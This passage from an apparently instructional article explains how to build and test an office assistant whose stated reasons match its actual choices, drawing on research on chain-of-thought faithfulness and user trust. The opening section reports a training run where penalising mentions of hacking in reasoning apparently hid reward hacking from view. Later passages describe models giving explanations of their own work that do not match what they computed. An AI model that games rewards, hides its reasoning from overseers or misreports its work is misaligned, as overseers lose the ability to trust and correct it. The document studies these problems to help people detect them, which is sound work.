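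The run was small and didn't contribute to any model Google released. But in a comparable Google run where the reasoning was no longer visible in this way, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which makes the penalty a convincing cause. Dragan and Popa use the incident to explain why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The mistake may not be rare, since Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* accuses another leading developer of making it more than once.

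A builder could repeat this mistake on a small scale. Suppose a reviewer marks down any reasoning that contains "I'm guessing which Sam the user means". The easiest way for the model to score better is to drop the sentence, and it may still guess just as often. The builder should instead reward the model for asking when the calendar doesn't show which Sam the user means, and should not score the reasoning text.

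### When written reasoning is informative

Written reasoning can still be useful evidence of how a model reached its answer. Suppose the assistant has to find an hour on Friday that suits eight people in three time zones. If the model can't do this without writing down intermediate results, its answer has to depend on what it writes. But it doesn't need to write anything to choose between two people named Sam, so a paragraph about that choice is probably weaker evidence.

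Experiments support the idea that the link depends on the task. Young describes research by Lanham and colleagues, who cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes to see whether the answer changed. The effect varied substantially from task to task. In Anthropic's tracing work, when Claude wrote out the steps for finding the square root of 0.64, its internal computation included the intermediate step it described, the square root of 64. But when it claimed to have calculated the cosine of a large number, the researchers found no sign of any calculation. So the text isn't reliable just because the task is difficult, since the model also has to be able to do the steps it writes.

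Incomplete reasoning can also be useful to the developers who maintain a system. Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that a chain of thought may help reveal bad behaviour even if it doesn't mirror the computation exactly. A developer who reads "the first event in the list is with Sam Ortiz, so I'll use that" has a good reason to test whether the order of the list matters. The order may still matter if no such sentence appears.

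A plan is a much stronger guarantee of an accurate explanation if other modules carry it out. When the intermediate representation contains `evt_204` and the calendar tool moves `evt_204`, the representation accurately shows what determined the change, because the tool had no other input. Wahde and Virgolin's proposal to draw explanations from executed steps works for the same reason. A plan that an agent writes and then ignores, as coding agents often do, doesn't provide this guarantee.

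Builders can use this to turn some reasons into facts that the log can confirm. Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which a model translates a question into code, and running the code produces the answer. An office assistant could likewise let ordinary code choose between people with the same name, and save the result:

```json
{
  "rule": "most_meetings_in_90_days",
  "counts": {"Sam Ortiz": 9, "Sam Reed": 2},
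  "chosen": "Sam Ortiz"
}
```

The assistant can now write "because you've had more meetings with Sam Ortiz", and this is causally true because the code would have chosen Sam Reed if the counts had been reversed. The rule can still pick the wrong Sam, but the user can see why and object to the rule. If a model had selected the rule, the log wouldn't show why. The method also works only for decisions that a builder can express in code, which rules out many questions of tone, relevance or judgement.

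### How users respond to reasoning

A false explanation does harm if people believe it. Sarkar recalls the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had tried to verify the cases by asking ChatGPT, which replied that they were real and could be found in legal databases. Sarkar also cites psychological research in which extra information made a request more persuasive even when irrelevant, and a study in which people trusted explanations with no real content.

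*Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) tested whether a better layout helps people find mistakes. The system breaks a solution into separate steps, each with its goal, assumptions and partial result. Users can click a step to see which earlier steps it depends on. If they find an error, they can write a correction at that step, and the model redoes everything after it.

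Eighty people each checked four solutions to school-level maths problems, two right and two wrong. Some saw the structured version, and the others saw an ordinary chain of thought.

| Measure | Structured steps | Ordinary reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use (1 to 7) | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| Usefulness (1 to 7) | 5.83 | 5.43 |
| Trust (1 to 7) | 6.13 | 6.03 |
| Solutions judged correctly | 62% | 68% |
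| Wrong solutions fixed, among people who spotted a mistake | 36% | 60% |

People found the structured version easier to use and more useful, the only statistically significant differences, but they were no better at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Both groups did poorly, since accepting all four solutions would have scored 50 percent. Only 13 of the 37 people with structured steps correctly spotted any mistake, compared with 24 of the 43 with ordinary reasoning, although chance could explain that gap in groups this small. Both groups still rated their trust above 6 out of 7.

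The structured solutions were also about three times as long, and Schröppel suggests that their length may have cancelled out the benefit of the layout. The study can't confirm this because length and layout changed together. Because it measured how useful people found the reasoning, not how confident they were in each judgment, it only indirectly supports the common worry that long explanations make people more confident without making them more accurate. It shows that a builder can't use ratings of an explanation as evidence that it helps people catch errors.

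Maths problems have steps that a user can check. For the request about Sam, the user can judge the result from a clear statement of the name, without seeing any of the model's reasoning. Sarkar similarly argues that explaining what a generated spreadsheet formula does is far more useful than explaining how the model produced it.

### Wording the reasons

An assistant should state its interpretation first and add a reason only when the user asks or when the reason would help them spot a misreading. The words it may use depend on what the software can support.

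| What supports the reason | What the assistant can write |
|---|---|
| Code applied a rule and logged the result | "I chose Sam Ortiz because you've had 9 meetings with Sam Ortiz in the past 90 days and 2 with Sam Reed." |
| A model made the choice, and the calendar contains relevant facts | "I took 'Sam' to mean Sam Ortiz. You had a meeting with Sam Ortiz this Thursday and have one with Sam Reed next Wednesday." |
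| A model suggested the reason afterwards, and the facts in it are true | "A possible reason is that you meet Sam Ortiz more often. I can't confirm that this decided the choice." |
| Nothing in the data supports the reason, such as "You prefer to see Sam Ortiz on Fridays" | Leave it out |

An explanation can use "because" only for reasons in the first row. A builder can move a reason up from the third row by testing it, for example by changing the fact it cites and checking whether the model's choice changes. The next section describes this kind of testing.

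For the second row, the log can show which information the software gave the model, but not which parts influenced its choice. The assistant should therefore write "I had your calendar and a saved note that you meant Sam Reed last time", rather than "I based this on your calendar". The software should build this list from its own log, because a model asked to name its sources may leave out the saved note. Some users will still read a fact placed next to a choice as the reason for it, which is another argument for keeping the list short.

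Sarkar proposes a general disclaimer, in which the system states that it can't explain its own behaviour and then offers arguments for and against its answer. For an assistant that moves meetings, labelling the doubtful reason is better than putting a warning on every message, because the user can see which claim to doubt without being led to doubt facts that the log supports.

The assistant doesn't have to show users its chain of thought. Many of the people interviewed for the Sidecar study couldn't follow their agent's trace, and a user who wants to know which Sam the assistant chose shouldn't have to search the trace for the name. The builder can keep the chain of thought, along with the record and the log, for finding faults.

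If the user asks why the assistant chose Sam Ortiz and the log contains no rule that explains the choice, the assistant could reply: "I took 'Sam' to mean Sam Ortiz, not Sam Reed. Both are in your calendar, and I can't say for certain why I chose Ortiz. If you meant Sam Reed, you can tap the name to change it."

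## Testing whether the messages help users

That reply tells the user what the log can't show, but a user who meant Sam Reed still has to notice the wrong name and tap it. A builder can learn how often users do this only by testing the assistant with people. Before that, the builder needs to check, without users, that the messages match what the assistant does. If the assistant sometimes states one date and uses another, a user may fail to correct the date because the message showed the right one.

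### Checking values and claims

The builder needs a test account with a copied calendar and a mail tool that records emails without sending them. They then write several hundred requests and note the intended meeting, date and mailing list for each. Some requests should be ambiguous, like the one about Sam, and in some the builder should make a tool fail, for instance by dropping the connection halfway through an email. Code can then make three comparisons:

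- **The direct reply with the values the tools received.** Any difference is a fault in how the software builds its messages.
- **Status updates and completion reports with the log.** The table of permitted wordings determines what counts as a match.
- **The values the tools received with the intended ones.** This gives the rate of misreadings, which the other two comparisons can't reveal.

If a test of *n* independent requests finds no mismatches, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, the upper limit of a 95 percent confidence interval. After 300 requests with no mismatch, for example, the assistant might still send a false message in about 1 percent of cases.

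### Changing the factor an explanation cites

Suppose the assistant explains, "I chose Sam Ortiz because you meet Sam Ortiz most often." To test this reason, the builder swaps the meeting counts in the test calendar, so that the user has met Ortiz twice and Reed nine times. The builder keeps the order of the calendar entries, the two upcoming meetings and the wording of the request the same. The builder then runs the request again in a new session, because seeing its earlier answer may bias the model (*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, 2025).

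Each version needs several runs because a model can answer the same request differently each time. If it chooses Ortiz in 19 of 20 runs with the original counts and in 6 of 20 with the swapped ones, the counts clearly affect its choice. The builder should also try a harmless change, such as replacing "move" with "shift". If that changes the choice as often as swapping the counts does, the test provides little evidence about the counts. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) criticises existing tests because they rarely measure sensitivity to the prompt separately.

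If the model still chooses Ortiz, the counts weren't necessary for that choice. They may still have contributed, because Ortiz's meeting also comes first in the list and either fact alone might be enough. The builder can check by changing only the order, then changing the order and the counts together.

In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) make many small changes to the text a model reads, and record whether each change altered the model's decision and whether the new explanation mentions it. Their score is the correlation between the two records, from −1 to 1. In their example, a model reads that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report and decides that Jordan wanted to be helpful. If adding the word "secretly" makes the model decide that Jordan wanted to take credit, a faithful explanation should mention the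 secrecy.

The choice of score makes a large difference. Suppose 100 changes to an assistant's calendar gave these invented results:

| | Explanation mentions the change | Explanation doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Choice changed | 18 | 12 |
| Choice stayed the same | 14 | 56 |

The explanations mention 18 of the 30 changes that mattered, or 60 percent. The correlation is only 0.39, because the explanations also mention 14 changes that made no difference. A third score, which counts a failure only when an explanation omits a change that altered the choice, is 88 percent. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) warns that this score can look nearly perfect when few choices change. It would be 98 percent if only two choices had changed and the explanations had mentioned neither change.

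In the two small models that Cheah and colleagues tested, correlations started near zero, and training raised them to as high as 0.664. The improvement carried over only weakly from one kind of change to another, so a builder should test the kinds of facts the assistant cites.

Passing the test shows that the choice depended on the cited fact under the tested conditions, but not how the model used that fact. Claude's explanation of how it had added 36 and 59 described the wrong method, yet it would have passed, because changing 59 to 58 would have changed both the answer and the explanation. Cheah and colleagues acknowledge a related criticism, that many such tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, not the mechanism that produced them.

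The test can also miss influences that the explanation leaves out. *Position* (2026) proposes changing the factors that a model's reasoning called decisive, but this wouldn't reveal the influence of a saved note that the reasoning didn't mention. The builder should therefore also change likely influences that the explanation doesn't cite. The test is better suited to a choice between two people named Sam than to the wording of an email. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) covers only two-way decisions and cautions against applying its results to open-ended tasks.

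### Planting misreadings

Once the messages match the record, the builder can test whether people use them to catch mistakes. Each participant sees a calendar with one meeting highlighted, along with the new date and the people who need to know. This gives them a definite intention, which participants in the in-car study lacked. The tester also gives them the request to make, "Move my meeting with Sam to Friday and tell the team", because people who choose their own words might remove the ambiguity.

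For some requests in the test, the software replaces one value in the intermediate representation before it builds the reply. The reply, the tool call and the completion report then all contain the same wrong value, as they would after a real misreading. Changing only the reply would instead test a message that misreports what the system is doing. The wrong value has to be plausible, such as another person named Sam, a different Friday or the department list. The software should leave most requests unchanged, and participants shouldn't know which ones it alters.

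| Measure | What to count |
|---|---|
| Noticing | Misread requests where the participant objects, opens the correction controls or later reports the mistake |
| Successful correction | Misread requests that end with the right meeting, date and recipients |
| False alarms | Correct requests that the participant objects to, and how many of these they change |
| Time | Seconds from the first message to the participant's last action, separately for correct and misread requests |
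| Final task success | All requests, correct and misread, that end with the intended result |

The tester should wait until the end of the session to ask about mistakes that participants didn't notice, because asking earlier would make them watch for mistakes. A live model will also make mistakes that the tester didn't plant. *Evaluating Generative AI in the Lab* (Park, Dillmann and colleagues, 2026) recommends logging delays and hallucinations (plausible but false output), so that researchers don't blame the interface for a fault in the model.

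*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) used a similar design. Each participant judged eight AI answers to difficult science and maths problems, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. The participants had finished high school but mostly couldn't solve the problems themselves. Each of the five groups had 25 people, and the table shows four of the groups.

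| What participants saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

The one-sided argument made people more willing to accept right answers and slightly more willing to accept wrong ones. Participants also rated it most favourably, calling it helpful in 83 percent of cases. Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided explanation helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. They may be right, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, and the fall from 54.2 to 46.9 percent could easily be due to chance. The result modestly supports naming the alternative in a reply, as in "Sam Ortiz, not Sam Reed".

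Half the answers in that study were wrong, so participants had good reason to be suspicious. People will probably check less when an assistant is usually right, and a test with planted misreadings should be closer to that situation.

### Explanations without content

In a 1978 study by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library copier. When the researcher had only five pages to copy, 60 percent agreed when given no reason, and 94 percent agreed when the researcher claimed to be in a rush. When the reason was "because I have to make copies", which explained nothing, 93 percent still agreed. Folkes didn't reproduce the result in a partial replication, *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1985), and found evidence that people do think about the reasons they hear.

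Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested real and empty explanations in a nutrition app. Thirty people used the app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad, and it recommended salad for lunch. One group saw no explanations, another saw real ones, and a third saw empty ones such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." Trust ratings were similar for real and empty explanations, and mostly lower without any. Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad, compared with four of the ten people in each of the other groups. The groups are too small to settle the question, but the results are a good reason to compare a new explanation with an empty one as well as with none.

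A larger recent experiment, which tested the same idea but didn't repeat the copier study, supports part of this result. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, had 189 people practise choosing the best age to claim US Social Security benefits, then tested them without help. People who had received real explanations missed the best age by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 years for those given empty explanations and 2.87 for those given none. People were equally satisfied with the agent whether its explanations were real or empty, but empty explanations didn't make them significantly more satisfied with the practice than no explanations did.

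False explanations can also backfire. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost at Eurovision. Fewer people followed the AI's advice when it gave plausible but false explanations than when it gave none.

An empty or false reason therefore doesn't always raise trust, but a message that contains one can still get a high trust rating. Palod and colleagues cite research by Sharma and colleagues in which people who saw a single response trusted it equally whether its explanation was faithful or unfaithful. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, people who trusted the system more looked at the underlying evidence less often (*r* = −0.29) and used the system's explanations slightly more often. If a new completion report raises trust, users may have learned that the assistant is reliable,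 or they may have stopped reading the names in it.

Replacing participants with LLMs doesn't solve the problem. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) had two LLMs judge energy forecasts with and without written explanations. The explanations didn't improve accuracy on any of five tasks, and a control with uninformative text suggested that adding text raised the LLMs' stated confidence regardless of its content. This is a useful warning about well-written explanations, but it doesn't show how often a person will notice the wrong Sam.

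### PaperTrail

Lower trust doesn't necessarily lead people to check more either. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that splits an LLM's answer about scientific papers into separate claims and matches each with evidence from the papers. It marks unsupported claims and lists relevant claims that the answer left out.

Twenty-six NASA researchers did two editing tasks, one on an LLM's summary of four papers on Mars exploration and the other on its defence of one of those papers. They used *PaperTrail* for one task and ordinary source links for the other. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, but the order of the interfaces varied.

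| Measure | Source links | *PaperTrail* | Effect size *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the LLM (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 | 0.44 |
| Reliance (1 means no edits) | 0.73 | 0.75 | Not significant |
| Confidence in the edited text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 | Not significant |

Trust in the LLM fell, but participants edited its text about as much as before. Martin-Boyle and colleagues offer three possible explanations. Learning a complicated interface may have taken time away from editing. Participants may have trusted the LLM less but relied on *PaperTrail* to warn them of problems. Or some participants may have become more trusting and others less, so the effects cancelled out in the average.

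The first explanation seems the most convincing, though the study can't rule out the other two. Participants had about 20 minutes per task, answers took around 90 seconds, and people rated *PaperTrail* as less usable than the source links. More than half mentioned the time limit, and P15 said it made them depend on the AI more.

The measure of reliance may also have missed useful edits, because it compares only the words in the original and edited texts, not their quality. If the only mistake in a 40-word email were the date, correcting "11 December" to "18 December" would change one word and leave reliance at about 0.98. Nobody scored the quality of the edited texts, so the study doesn't show whether *PaperTrail* helped people remove errors. A test with planted misreadings would have measured that directly.

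### A scorecard for 1,000 requests

Suppose an assistant misreads 80 of 1,000 requests and users correct 38 percent of those misreadings, the rate in the soccer-viewing study. They correct about 30 and leave about 50. The builder could try to halve the misreadings, perhaps by asking better questions, or to double the correction rate with clearer replies. The table compares the two options, using the earlier example values of 10 for each correction and 40 for each misreading that remains.

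| Version | Misread | Corrected | Remaining | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 80 | 30 | 50 | 2,288 |
| Half as many misreadings | 40 | 15 | 25 | 1,144 |
| Twice the correction rate (76%) | 80 | 61 | 19 | 1,376 |

(The losses use unrounded numbers.) Doubling the correction rate leaves fewer misreadings uncorrected, but users have to make about 61 corrections instead of 15. With these values, halving the misreadings is better overall. Doubling the correction rate is better only if a remaining misreading does more than about eight times as much harm as a correction.

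The test also has to count the 920 requests that the assistant understood. With the current version, if users wrongly change 2 percent of these, they add about 18 new mistakes, for a total of 68 wrong results. Suppose a more alarming reply raises the correction rate to 60 percent but leads users to change 5 percent of correct requests. That leaves 32 misreadings and adds 46 new mistakes, for a total of 78 wrong results, so fewer tasks succeed even though users correct more of the misreadings.

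### How many people to test

To tell a correction rate of 38 percent from one of 60 percent, a builder needs about 80 independent misread trials for each version. This assumes the usual 5 percent significance level (the chance of seeing a difference when there is none) and 80 percent power (the chance of detecting a difference this large if it exists). With *p*₁ = 0.38, *p*₂ = 0.60 and their average *p* = 0.49, the number of trials per version is:

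*n* = [1.96√(2*p*(1 − *p*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)² ≈ 80

Smaller improvements need far larger tests. Telling 38 percent from 45 percent takes about 780 trials per version.

Eighty misread trials can come from fewer than 80 people, but ten people with eight trials each would be far too few, because trials by the same person are not independent. Someone who checks every name will probably catch most of the planted mistakes, and someone who never reads the reply will miss them all. If different people test each version, the required number of trials grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of misread trials per person and ρ is the correlation between them. With four trials each and an assumed correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1.9, so the builder needs about 152 trials from 38 people per version.

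The analysis also has to account for these repeats. Lukassen and colleagues used mixed-effects models, which allow for several judgements being about the same case. A builder can use the same kind of model to allow for differences between people and between requests.

### Release criteria and monitoring

The builder should set the conditions for release before seeing the results. The thresholds below are judgement calls, but they suit an assistant that can email sixty people.

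| What to check | Condition for release |
|---|---|
| Values and claimed actions | No mismatch in 1,000 varied test requests, including ones with tool failures |
| Emails | The assistant always shows the recipients and gives the user time to cancel |
| Reasons with "because" | Code applied the stated rule, or changing the cited fact changed the choice |
| Successful correction | Clearly higher than with the current version in a large enough test |
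| Final task success | Higher than with the current version, including mistakes that users introduced |
| Time | No more extra time on correct requests than the builder allowed in advance |

A trust rating can still help explain why people ignore or dislike a message, but a high one shouldn't make up for a failure in any of these rows.

After release, the undo rate shows how often users reverse the assistant's actions, but it can't show on its own how often the assistant misreads requests. About 30 corrections could mean that the assistant misread 80 requests and users corrected 38 percent of them, or that it misread 40 and users corrected 76 percent. Users also undo actions because they have changed their minds. To get a separate estimate of how often it misreads requests, the assistant can occasionally ask, after a randomly chosen request, "Which meeting did you mean?" and list both Sams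 without selecting either. The users' answers can then be compared with its own interpretations.

To find which fields the assistant misreads most often, the builder can divide the number of corrections to each field by the number of requests in which the assistant had to infer that field. Suppose users correct 18 dates and 12 mailing lists in a week. If the assistant inferred 900 dates and 100 lists, users corrected 2 percent of the dates and 12 percent of the lists, so the lists need attention first.

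Whenever a message doesn't match the log and the software sends the plain template instead, the software should save both versions for the builder. Even one mismatch in a name, date or recipient is worth investigating, and a sudden increase in mismatches after a model update is a good reason to restore the previous model and repeat the tests.
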